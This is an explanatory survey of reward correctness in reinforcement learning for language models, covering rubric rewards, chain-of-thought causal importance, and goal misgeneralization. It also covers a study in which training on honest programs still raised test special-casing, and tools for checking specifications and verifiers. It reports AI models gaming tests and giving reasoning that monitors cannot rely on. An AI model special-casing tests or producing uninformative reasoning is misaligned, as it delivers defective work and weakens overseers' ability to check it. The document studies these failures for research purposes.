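*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the faults in solutions from a model trained on outcomes. Some solutions use an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Others reach the right number by coincidence, as when crossing out the 6s in 16/64 leaves the correct value, 1/4. Others contain a "miracle step", where the right expression appears after reasoning that does not lead to it.

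### Whether the written reasoning matters

Even sound reasoning may have little to do with how a model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once. Let T be the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reasoning, and let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k of them. The causal importance of the reasoning is then

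(1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where the sum runs over k from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model is already as likely to give its answer after the first word as after the last, the score is zero and the reasoning made no difference.

They also measured sufficiency. They removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if that model gave the same answer both times.

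Yu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, with a reward that depended only on the answer. Training improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and sufficiency on 17. On one kind of puzzle, which asks for a series of matrix operations, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

Where both scores ended low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. The written reasoning was therefore mostly unnecessary on those puzzles, and the reward gave the model no incentive to make it useful. This would not have hurt a designer who wanted only answers, but one who planned to monitor the model by reading its reasoning would have lost the information they needed. Adding either score to the reward generally raised both without lowering accuracy.

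*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, RLVR improved the models from early in training, including on new questions. The improvement held for every number of attempts per question up to 1,024.

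Both results can be true, because correct reasoning and reasoning that the model depends on are different things. Rewarding answers can also improve reasoning without making it reliable. Suppose half of a model's solutions use sound reasoning and are right 90 per cent of the time, while the other half use unsound reasoning and are right 20 per cent of the time. Then 55 per cent of all solutions are right, and about 82 per cent of those use sound reasoning. If training makes all right solutions more common by the same factor until no wrong ones remain, the share with sound reasoning rises from 50 to about 82 per cent. The other 18 per cent still use unsound reasoning, because they earn the same reward.

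### Grading the reasons themselves

An exact check of reasoning requires an exact definition of a good reason. Arunkumar and colleagues could supply one by using authorization policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's requests. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features determined any decision.

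A set of features is a sufficient reason for a decision if it fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if no feature can be dropped without losing sufficiency. Suppose a policy blocks a request only when an intern sends data to a public website. "The user is an intern and the destination is public" is a minimal sufficient reason for blocking it. Adding that the message contains a password leaves the reason sufficient but not minimal.

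A model receives a request, the policy and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. The exact reward combines two quantities. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the largest share of any one minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers. The score is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

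Arunkumar and colleagues compared this reward with simpler checks, including one that tested only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Before training, they measured how often each check scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. The decision check had an error of 0.504, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision.

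It also soon stopped being useful for training. The prompt already contained the decision, so nearly every explanation repeated it correctly. In 137 of the 150 training steps, all the explanations in a group earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from. The true score fell from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error.

Another check measured how far the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient reason insufficient, so a model can cite almost every feature without lowering its score on this check, and the trained model did. On new policies, that score reached 0.940, while the model's true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features, of which only three mattered, and still got full marks on the check. Its precision was 3/8, so even with perfect recall its true score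 was only 0.55.

The table compares these runs with others from the same experiment. Every run began with a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Reward used in training | Applied without error? | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | Yes | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Right decision only | Yes | 0.714 |
| Cited features suffice | Yes | 0.667, 0.639 |
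| Recall without precision | Yes | 0.692 |
| Exact formula, but a language model identifies the cited features | No | 0.865 |
| Exact formula, but with one rule of the policy missing | No | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Exact formula, but each feature has a 15% chance of being misread | No | 0.678, 0.648 |

Applying a check without error did not ensure a good result. A fallible language model that assessed roughly the right thing did much better than flawless checks of the wrong thing, though there was only one such run. Errors were sometimes harmful too, as the last row shows. Freedom from error mattered less than whether a reward usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, which Arunkumar and colleagues propose measuring before training.

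The size of the damage from padding did not replicate. In ten comparisons with different software and settings, the model trained on sufficiency always ended below the one trained on the exact reward, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, versus an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller gap, but none accounted for it.

The exact reward raised the true score to a mean of 0.871. The measured reward could not diverge from the true one, because the same formula defined both. The experiment did show that the model could learn from this reward and apply what it learned to new policies.

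Arunkumar and colleagues chose the formula, so their target was exact by definition, but a person reading the explanations might want something else. The formula depends on which features an explanation mentions, so an explanation could name the right features, misdescribe how the policy uses them, and still score 1.

The test on real public policies also shows how the formula can favour padding. The model that had learned to pad scored 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two models trained on the exact reward, although the differences were within the margin of error. Many of these policies have only a few features, so citing all of them lowers precision only slightly. If two of three features matter, citing all three scores 0.8, while citing only one of those two scores 0.67. Whether the padded explanation is better depends on what the reader needs it for.

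## Bad habits learned under correct grading

Suppose every answer a policy gives in training receives exactly the grade its designer would have given, so that the measured reward on the training prompts is the true reward. The policy can still turn out badly in two ways, both of which researchers have produced on purpose. The training method can make changes that lower the reward even though the grades are correct, and a policy that does well on the training prompts can behave differently on new ones.

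### Training on honest answers only

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (August 2025), ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout tried to make a model hack more by training it only on answers that did not hack. They used coding problems whose prompts included test cases, one of them wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three integers, and the wrong test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct program returns 0 and fails that test. A program can pass it only by special-casing, for instance with a line that returns 20 for exactly those inputs. The researchers counted any program that special-cased a test as a hack.

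The experiment had four steps:

1. They sampled answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. About 28 per cent of the answers were hacks.
2. They drew ten answers to each problem, picked honest ones, and discarded any hacks that remained. A language model did the first grading. The researchers then read through many of the answers themselves and removed two or three hacks that it had missed, which left 146 answers.
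3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to imitate these answers, including the reasoning before each program. They left out the system prompt, so each answer now followed an ordinary request.
4. They measured how often the trained model hacked on new problems of the same kind.

The model hacked significantly more often than before, although every program it had learned from was honest. Hacking fell when the researchers trained on the honest answers with the system prompt left in place. They call removing the prompt re-contextualization.

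### What the honest answers contained

The model wrote honest programs, but its reasoning beforehand often focused on the tests. It mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and noted that one was wrong in 20 per cent. In the problem about the smallest integer, the model noticed the faulty test, considered writing a condition to work around it, and then wrote the correct program.

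A small calculation shows how such answers could increase hacking. Let t be the share of answers whose reasoning dwells on passing the tests, h₁ the hack rate after such reasoning, and h₀ the hack rate after any other reasoning. The overall rate is

t · h₁ + (1 − t) · h₀.

Imitating honest programs should lower h₁, but imitating the reasoning that came with them raises t, because the encouraging prompt had filled the sample with talk of tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that t rises from 10 to 50 per cent, h₁ falls from 40 to 25 per cent and h₀ stays at 2 per cent. The hack rate then rises from 5.8 to 13.5 per cent. If a different model starts with t at 80 per cent and all the other values are the same, its hack rate falls from 32.4 to 13.5 per cent.

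The results with other OpenAI models fit this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's answers without the system prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already had high hack rates. In every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

The comparison across models also tested another explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when the outputs have no visible connection to the trait. This mostly happens when the two models share the same origin. Since GPT-4o-mini's answers also affected other models, ariana_azarbal and colleagues conclude that the effect wasn't purely subliminal. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may have contributed there.

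### How much the experiment supports

One reader of the post suggested that discarding hacks might have left mostly problems that are hard to hack, so the data would have taught the model to talk about hacking where it had little chance to do it. The researchers replied that they had kept many problems that the model often hacked by drawing ten answers per problem. Even if the model hacks a problem 80 per cent of the time, ten independent attempts include at least one honest answer about 89 per cent of the time.

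Another objection concerned the post's most striking comparison, in which re-contextualized training on honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on hacks alone. Standard training kept the system prompt that encouraged hacking, so the model could learn to hack when told to without also hacking on ordinary requests. A fairer comparison would remove the prompt in both cases, and the researchers report that training on hacks without the prompt produced the most hacking. This objection doesn't affect the finding that GPT-4o-mini hacked more than it had before training.

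The experiment was also small, using 146 answers and one kind of coding task. A multiple-choice version did produce the same effect, and it needed no judge because the model chose between an honest program and a special-cased one. Nobody had yet trained a model on the honest programs with the reasoning removed. If hacking still rose after that training, discussion of tests in the reasoning could not be the whole cause. Several commenters expected all or most of the increase to disappear.

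The experiment also does not explain why the most capable models hack. The researchers write that re-contextualization is almost certainly not the cause. One commenter noted that developers use similar methods for good purposes, generating answers with a carefully written prompt and then training a model to give those answers without the prompt. The experiment suggests that filtering the answers for correct outcomes may not remove all of the prompt's influence.

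### Grading the answer and grading the reasons

Alex Turner, who supervised the work, thinks the result supports a view of reward he had defended since 2022. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a correct reward can strengthen a bad reason for a good action. Here, training strengthened the habit of considering a special case along with the decision not to write one.

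A commenter pointed out that this combines two claims. The first is that training on a text makes the model produce similar reasoning more often, which is nearly true by definition. The second, stronger claim is that training strengthens the internal process that originally produced the answer. But training favours any change that makes the same words more likely, and the easiest such change may involve a different process. The experiment supports the first claim but provides little evidence about the second.

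A more basic objection to the phrase "perfect labels" is that the grading was exact for the program but wrong for the output as a whole. The output also included the reasoning, which training reinforced even though the grades didn't cover it. A designer who read the whole output might have rejected an answer that planned to work around a faulty test, even if the program that followed was honest.

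In a related conjecture, Ren and colleagues attribute the shortcuts they found to rewards that depend only on the final answer, because guessing and then checking is then always better than giving up. They suggest a controlled training experiment to test this. If they are right, the remedy is to penalise shortcuts in the process as well as wrong answers.

Grading the whole output would probably have removed the worst examples here, but perhaps not the habit. The researchers looked at ten random answers and found two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. The borderline one said that the program would pass all the given tests, as a careful programmer might. No single answer of that sort deserves rejection. The problem may be how often they occur, which a grader cannot assess when it judges one output at a time.

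The experiment also differs from ordinary RLVR, in which the policy answers the same prompts it trains on and training favors the answers that earn more reward. In the invented example, answers that dwell on the tests are honest 60 per cent of the time before training, and other answers 98 per cent. An exact grader would give answers that dwell on the tests less reward on average, so RLVR would tend to make them rarer. Re-contextualized training doesn't compare answers this way, because it imitates a fixed set of answers that came from a different prompt.

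The result is therefore consistent with the claim that an exact reward rises only when the true reward does. If the researchers had tracked the reward on ordinary requests during training, they would have seen it fall, since they later found the extra hacks using the same standard by which they had approved the training answers. The experiment does refute the belief that training on correctly labelled answers must produce a policy that gives correct answers.

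A model's tendency to hack can also change without any grading. Anthropic researchers changed it by fine-tuning a model on artificial documents, and most of the change came within the first 64 steps, or about 59 million tokens. They list the large volume of text as a limitation, because it may have made the effect stronger than it would be with more natural training data.

### The coin at the end of every level

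Even if a reward is exact and rises throughout training, it does not determine what the policy will do in new situations. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not want.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully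 to the end.

The reward was correct on every training level, but "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" described the same behaviour there. If two reward functions agree on everything that can happen on the training levels, every policy earns the same average reward in training under both. Training on either one, with the same random choices, therefore produces the same agent. Which goal the agent goes on to pursue depends on the learning algorithm and the network, not on which reward the designer had in mind. Langosco and colleagues expect the learned goal to be one that is easier to learn, for example because it depends on simpler features.

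In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a maze agent was trained with a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. They call this goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines. A designer who wanted it to seek yellow objects would have been satisfied, and the training reward would have been the same in either case.

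Telling a wrong goal from incompetence takes some care. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as behaviour that earns low reward in a new environment but looks more like that of an agent pursuing some reward than that of an unoptimised policy. They could make this comparison exactly only in a small grid world. Success rates can also give the misleading impression that an agent has partly learned the right goal. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. According to the paper, the difference could plausibly have come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

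Changing the training levels helped much more than changing the grader could have. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the levels, agents went for it far more often in the test. The reward rule stayed the same, but on some levels it now gave different results for reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

### Language models that answer only where they trained

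Evidence from language models is more recent and more artificial. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) includes an early case with Gopher, a DeepMind model. Gopher was given a prompt whose worked examples all involved asking the user for missing values, and it then asked redundant questions when nothing was missing. It learned this from the prompt, without reinforcement learning. The models that listed trains by name when they should have found a rule are a similar case, because both kinds of answer were correct on the puzzle they were solving.

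Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a cleaner demonstration with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", before each of a set of easy multiple-choice science questions. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions with label A correctly and refuses those with label B, while Bob does the reverse. The model learned to play each character about half the time.

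The model then went through reinforcement learning on 480 prompts with label A, with a pass/fail reward for the answer. It learned to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on label A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on label B. Because the questions were the same under both labels, a lack of knowledge cannot explain the fall. Training on label B instead made the model answer as Bob and ruined its performance on label A.

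The verifier graded every answer correctly, but training that improved the model on questions with one label made it useless on the same questions with another label. The effect also appeared in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and with two different sets of questions instead of labels. In a test with twenty characters, each answering under three of six labels, training on three of the labels raised accuracy on those three to about 60 per cent and reduced it to zero on the other three.

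Barzdukas and colleagues also tried updating the model over time. Each question had a year, and each of three characters answered questions up to its own cut-off year and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 moved the model towards the character with the 2025 cut-off, and further training on 2026 questions moved it towards the next. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

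These experiments contained no character that answered every question, so reinforcement learning had no general policy to select. A theorem in the paper describes what might happen if there were one. It models a policy as a mixture of fixed characters, whose shares change in the same way as those of the answer groups in the earlier softmax example. Characters that earn less than the maximum reward disappear, and among those tied for the maximum, the ones that started out more common grow faster.

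Suppose Alice starts with 30 per cent of the mixture, a general character who answers under both labels has 10 per cent, and one who always fails has the other 60 per cent. Suppose also that Alice and the general character are always right on label A. By the time 99 per cent of training answers pass, Alice has about 95 per cent of the mixture and the general character only 4 per cent. An exact grader makes no difference, because their answers on label A are equally good.

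The experiment doesn't show whether real models contain anything like Alice. The researchers planted the characters and the labels, and they acknowledge that the demonstrations may not resemble natural failures. They were partly motivated by the worry that a capable model might behave well only on tasks it recognises as training. The experiment reproduces that outward pattern without any planning by the model, but it doesn't establish how likely the pattern is to arise by itself.

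### Whether to call these failures reward hacking

The argument against calling these habits reward hacking starts from the definitions. Skalse and colleagues' formal definition requires a gap between a proxy and the true reward, and there was no gap on the training answers in these experiments. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) similarly defines a single response as a hack if it earns the proxy reward but would fail once the loophole is removed. None of the 146 honest programs meets that description. Shah and colleagues also present goal misgeneralization as a different mechanism from specification gaming.

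The argument for calling these habits reward hacking is based on behaviour. A model that special-cases a faulty test gives the user the same defective program whether the cause was a bad reward or a leftover habit of reasoning. ariana_azarbal and colleagues observe that people now commonly use "reward hacking" for behaviour that looks as if some proxy would reward it, such as taking shortcuts or misleading users about whether a problem has been solved. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) goes further and counts guessing the right option in a multiple-choice question as implicit reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without the intended reasoning.

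The cases are easier to classify if we separate what happened in training from what the trained policy does. For comparison, we include the model described earlier that learned to copy a hint.

| Case | Wrong answers rewarded in training? | Later behaviour satisfies a visible check? | Later behaviour meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the hint | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model trained on honest programs | No | Yes, when it special-cases the tests | No |
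| CoinRun agent with the coin moved | No | No | No |

The model trained on honest programs is gaming a specification when it special-cases the tests in its prompt, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so. The CoinRun agent runs past the coin and gets no reward, so it isn't gaming anything. The model that refuses questions with the wrong label also fails by its designer's reward. Calling either failure reward hacking would stretch the term to cover a policy that gets no reward.

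The narrow usage seems better for training because it helps identify the right fix. A reward hack in the narrow sense calls for a better specification or verifier. Moving a few coins helped the CoinRun agent, but no improvement to the verifier would have. Under the narrow usage, a grader that is exact for the target ends reward hacking in training. This means that the rewards are correct, but not that the policy will always behave as intended later.

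In the broader sense of "reward hacking", the experiment with honest programs is a counterexample to the claim that a perfect verifier removes it. So a developer who catches a model special-casing tests can't be sure that any reward in its training was wrong, and correcting every wrong reward might not stop the special-casing. An exact grader would still be useful after training if it could run on the policy's outputs, because it would reject the special-cased programs and record the missed coins.

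## Ways to bring the specification closer to the target

A specification doesn't show what its author left out. The training record doesn't show it either, because the record looks the same whichever accepted outputs are wrong. Closing the gap therefore takes information about the target from somewhere else. Before training, this could be the original request, outputs that somebody knows to be right or wrong, or answers with trusted scores. During training, a person or a slower program can check some of the accepted answers. (Keeping the policy close to a reference policy limits the damage from a gap but doesn't help anyone find it.)

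### Translating the specification back into English

The direct way to compare a specification with a request is to give both to a language model and prompt it to check whether they agree. Amster and colleagues argue that this biases the answer, because a model that has just processed "sort a list" tends to interpret the specification as describing sorting. Their tool, claimcheck, uses two models. The first receives only the formal specification and describes in English what it guarantees. The second receives this description and the request, but not the specification, and outputs whether the two mean the same thing.

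One request in their tests is for a method that removes the front element of an array `a`. The contract requires the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which in Dafny means every element except the last, when the correct slice is `a[1..]`. A reader who knows what the method is for could easily miss the difference. The first model had not been given the method's purpose, and it described the result as containing all elements except the last. The second model then identified that the contract removed the wrong end.

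To measure accuracy, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a request and a specification. The specifications are Dafny contracts and theorem statements in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Each unfaithful pair is a correct pair with one side deliberately damaged, and Dafny still verifies all 182 of the damaged Dafny pairs. In about a third of all pairs, the specification has been rewritten without changing its meaning, for instance by adding a double negation, so a model can't score well just by noticing edits.

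The score is the average of two rates, the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of unfaithful pairs rejected, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Claimcheck scored between 87.9 and 93.1 per cent, depending on the language, while a single model that saw both texts scored between 79.6 and 84.0. Part of the gain came from claimcheck's instructions, which list harmless rewrites and common faults. With the same list, the single model scored between 83.0 and 88.9. Most of the remaining gain came from rejecting fewer faithful pairs. In Lean, claimcheck rejected 88.4 per cent of the unfaithful pairs, fewer than the 95.9 per cent rejected by the single model with the list.

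Claimcheck accepted about 92 per cent of faithful Dafny contracts and rejected 94.5 per cent of unfaithful ones. If 100 of the 1,000 contracts in a training set were unfaithful and these rates held, claimcheck would remove about 95 unfaithful contracts and 75 faithful ones, reducing the unfaithful share from 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. That starting share is realistic. Tan's tasks come from the Vericoding benchmark, and according to Amster and colleagues, the Vericoding team read its specifications by hand and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated.

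The rates may be worse on specifications that nobody damaged on purpose. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of the unfaithful statements were the negation of the correct one, which is easy to spot. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison that used Lean statements written by models and labelled by people. In that comparison, translating back into English had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.65, against 0.85 for showing a model both texts. The benefit also depends on the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored between 91.4 and 94.8 per cent when it saw both texts. With the list of rewrites and faults, it scored within a point of a claimcheck variant in which it also saw the specification.

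Claimcheck's only information about the target is the request, so it can't determine what an ambiguous request means. For example, it would pass either reading of "remove duplicates".

### Outputs that a specification should reject

A specification can also be too weak in ways that only examples reveal. Lahiri describes a test that needs pairs of inputs and correct outputs but no program. A good specification accepts every correct pair. The tester then replaces the correct outputs with wrong ones and measures completeness as the fraction of these that the specification rejects.

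Huang and colleagues automate this for Dafny. A language model proposes inputs, the researchers run an existing program to get the correct outputs, and a model proposes plausible wrong outputs. One of their examples is a method that returns the largest item in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The weaker contract in the table applies only to non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every item. The stronger contract also requires the result to be in the list.

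| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Weaker contract | Stronger contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

Dafny can verify the program against either contract, but the weaker contract rejects only one of the four wrong outputs and the stronger one rejects three. A further clause about empty lists would reject the fourth. Huang and colleagues built 58,256 such tests for 5,002 programs, spending about $250 on model calls, and then used the tests as part of a training reward. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model's contracts rejected 24.3 per cent of wrong outputs on new programs, up from 18.2 per cent.

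Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these tests treat the program's output as correct. If the program has a bug, a contract that describes the buggy behaviour exactly gets full marks. The method therefore makes a contract match the code more closely, which helps only if the code already does what its user wants.

Users can quickly supply the missing information by answering well-chosen questions. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which generates several programs for a request and looks for inputs on which they disagree. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, the user might be asked whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the rate at which they correctly judged AI-written code from 40 to 84 per cent. But it can't reveal a misunderstanding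 that all the programs share, because they won't disagree about it.

Another approach is to search for a trivial program that satisfies the contract. Amster and colleagues mention AlphaVerus, a system for generating verified code, which runs such a search because a model rewarded for verified code would otherwise learn to weaken the specification. This kind of search would probably have found the program that returned zero in Tan's experiment. Someone still has to decide whether the trivial program is wrong, since zero is the right answer to some problems.

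### Attacking the verifier before training

A program that applies a good specification may still have bugs. Software engineers often look for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on large numbers of strange inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers. Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic answers, commands to software tools and short programs, along with a stricter version of each. A generator then produced answers of known correctness for both versions to grade. Any answer that the faulty version accepted and the strict one rejected was a candidate exploit.

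The faulty verifiers accepted 83 per cent of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87 per cent of the wrong commands and 56 per cent of the wrong programs, while the strict verifiers accepted none. Ray also added the stricter checks one at a time. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the error rate from 83 to 23 per cent. Checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and comparing numbers more strictly removed the remaining errors. For programs, no longer accepting printed text as proof of a correct result cut the rate from 55 to 26 per cent, and hidden tests removed the remaining errors.

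Because Ray planted these bugs, the rates are weak evidence about the verifiers that developers use. Ray therefore also tested some existing open-source checkers. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the expected value appeared somewhere in the text, but the response did not present it as the final answer. Ray describes this as a mismatch with a stricter rule about format, and a developer with a looser rule might not call it a bug.

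A second checker, based on the algebra library SymPy, accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones. But it could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. Ray warns that a low error rate can simply mean that a checker accepts few formats. In an extreme case, the checker for tool commands accepted no wrong commands, but only because it couldn't read any of the test strings.

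Fuzzing takes little compute and needs no policy, so developers can do it before any training. They could also use the renaming check for puzzles about trains in this way. Ray's method gets its outside information from the generator's record of which answers are wrong, which covers only the kinds of mistake that Ray thought of. Ray treats the strict verifier as a stand-in for correctness, so the verifier's error rate of zero applies only to the answers in the test.

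### How often a verifier prefers the worse answer

The share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts is a poor measure for verifiers that give partial credit. Arunkumar and colleagues instead use selection error, which they also applied to explanations. It measures how often a verifier ranks the worse of two outputs higher, with a tie counting as half.

In one training run by Arunkumar and colleagues, selection error was a better guide to the result than the size of the verifier's mistakes. The verifier, a language model, at first gave explanations an average score of 0.884, when their true average was 0.731. The researchers informally expected the policy to exploit these inflated scores. But the verifier's selection error was only 0.090, and the trained policy did about as well as policies trained on the exact reward.

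Across their original runs, the loss in true score compared with training on the exact reward was roughly

β · s · u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the answers to a prompt earned different rewards. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrated answers on average and 0.77 for those that underrated them. With s at 0.2 and u at 0.5, the loss would be 0.18 for an overrating verifier and 0.08 for an underrating one. When they repeated the experiment with different software, the constants fell to about 0.57 and 0.18, which would make the losses 0.06 and 0.02. The formula therefore can't forecast the size of the damage. Overrating did more harm in both versions, and Arunkumar and colleagues recommend erring towards verifiers that underrate.

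A pass/fail verifier can have a low selection error even when most of the answers it accepts are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, a wrong answer can at best tie with a correct one, so the selection error is half the share of wrong answers that pass. The earlier policy gave 1 per cent correct answers, 4 per cent accepted errors and 95 per cent rejected answers. Of every 99 wrong answers, 4 pass, so the selection error is about 0.02, although 80 per cent of the answers that pass are wrong. If training makes the accepted errors more common, the selection error on the policy's own answers rises towards 0.5, the level of a coin flip.

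The measurement is therefore useful only if the test answers include the kind that training will make common. Arunkumar and colleagues included explanations padded with irrelevant features, which the policy later learned to write. They could also calculate every true score from a formula. Where no such formula exists, somebody would have to judge the test answers against the target.

### Auditing accepted answers during training

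Checks made before training can miss an exploit that the policy finds later. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes to keep auditing accepted answers against the target during training. The simplest way to use these audits is to change the policy's parameters to make the audited errors rarer. But correct and wrong answers depend on many of the same parameters, so this can also make correct answers rarer, as it initially did in a small simulation.

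The paper's method, projected audit correction, avoids this side effect. Let g be the change of parameters that raises the pass rate fastest. The method takes the direction that makes audited errors rarer and removes the component along g. The resulting direction is perpendicular to g, so a small step along it leaves the pass rate unchanged. Every accepted answer is either correct or an accepted error, so if the step makes accepted errors less likely, correct answers become more likely by the same amount.

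Training then follows g plus λ times the correction, where λ sets the correction's strength. If the audits cover all accepted errors, those errors become rarer whenever

λ · ‖P∇p_H‖² > ∇p_H · g.

As before, p_H is the probability of an accepted error. The gradient ∇p_H is the direction in which that probability grows fastest, and P removes the part along g. The left side is the rate at which the correction reduces accepted errors, and the right side is the rate at which ordinary training increases them. When the inequality holds, correct answers also become more common, provided the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

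For example, a softmax policy with one parameter for each group might produce 30 per cent correct answers, 30 per cent accepted errors and 40 per cent rejected answers. Ordinary training increases correct answers and accepted errors at a rate of 0.0432 each. The correction raises the parameter for correct answers and lowers the one for accepted errors by the same amount. Accepted errors start to fall once λ exceeds 0.96. When λ is 2, they fall at a rate of 0.0468 while correct answers rise at 0.1332. The pass rate still rises at 0.0864, as it did without the correction.

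The researchers tested the method on the model that had learned to copy a hint. Without audits, training left 2.2 per cent of its answers correct. With the correction and an audit of every accepted answer, 97.2 per cent were correct. When each accepted answer had a one in four chance of being audited, 95.2 per cent were correct.

The result with full auditing is unsurprising, because a team that could check every accepted answer against the target could use that check as its verifier. The result with partial auditing is more useful, but the task suited the method. Most of the accepted errors probably came from copying the hint, so correcting the audited ones would also suppress the others. The method might do worse on errors as varied as the 55 different wrong programs that Zhang found on one problem.

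Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers is also a lot of work. A run with 100,000 accepted answers would need about 25,000 audits, which a slow program could do but people hardly could. Auditing fewer answers makes the correction less reliable. If a team audits 1 per cent of accepted answers at random, it can give each error it finds a weight of 100 so that the estimated direction is right on average, but any single estimate may be far off. Wrong audit labels can also weaken the correction, according to the paper.

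### Whether a repair needs its own repair

One objection to all these methods is that each adds a check that can itself be wrong. Claimcheck relies on a language model's judgement, completeness tests cover a finite number of outputs, Ray's strict verifier is only a written set of rules, and auditors make mistakes. Leaving the verdict to the user, as Lahiri does, doesn't solve this problem, because users can judge only the cases they are shown.

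The specification can still be improved, although the objection rules out a guarantee. If claimcheck misses 5.5 per cent of faulty contracts and a separate set of tests misses 20 per cent, using both would let through about 1.1 per cent, provided their mistakes are independent. They may not be, because two checks that rely on similar language models are likely to miss some of the same faults, and training favours whatever gets past both.

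One reply is that a short specification is easier to check than a long program. Lahiri gives the example of a class invariant, a condition that must always hold for a whole module of code. One good invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions, and a person can read it carefully. The specification for sorting a list fits in two clauses, however complicated the sorting program is.

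But a short specification can contain a serious mistake in a single symbol. Expert reviewers had labelled the two-line specification for common elements "strong", yet it accepted an empty list as the result. It said that an item is in the result only if it is in both lists, when it should have said "if and only if". A specification can also be short only because it uses definitions from elsewhere, which somebody has to check too.

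A complete specification may be possible for some narrow tasks. Lahiri's best example is 3DGen, a system that turns English descriptions of network data formats into specifications in a special-purpose language. A verified compiler then turns each specification into a parser, a program that reads data in that format. Lahiri reports that 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. Since the compiler derives the parser from the specification, no policy can search for a program that satisfies the specification in an unintended way. The translation from English could still be wrong, so 3DGen generates tests to help refine it.

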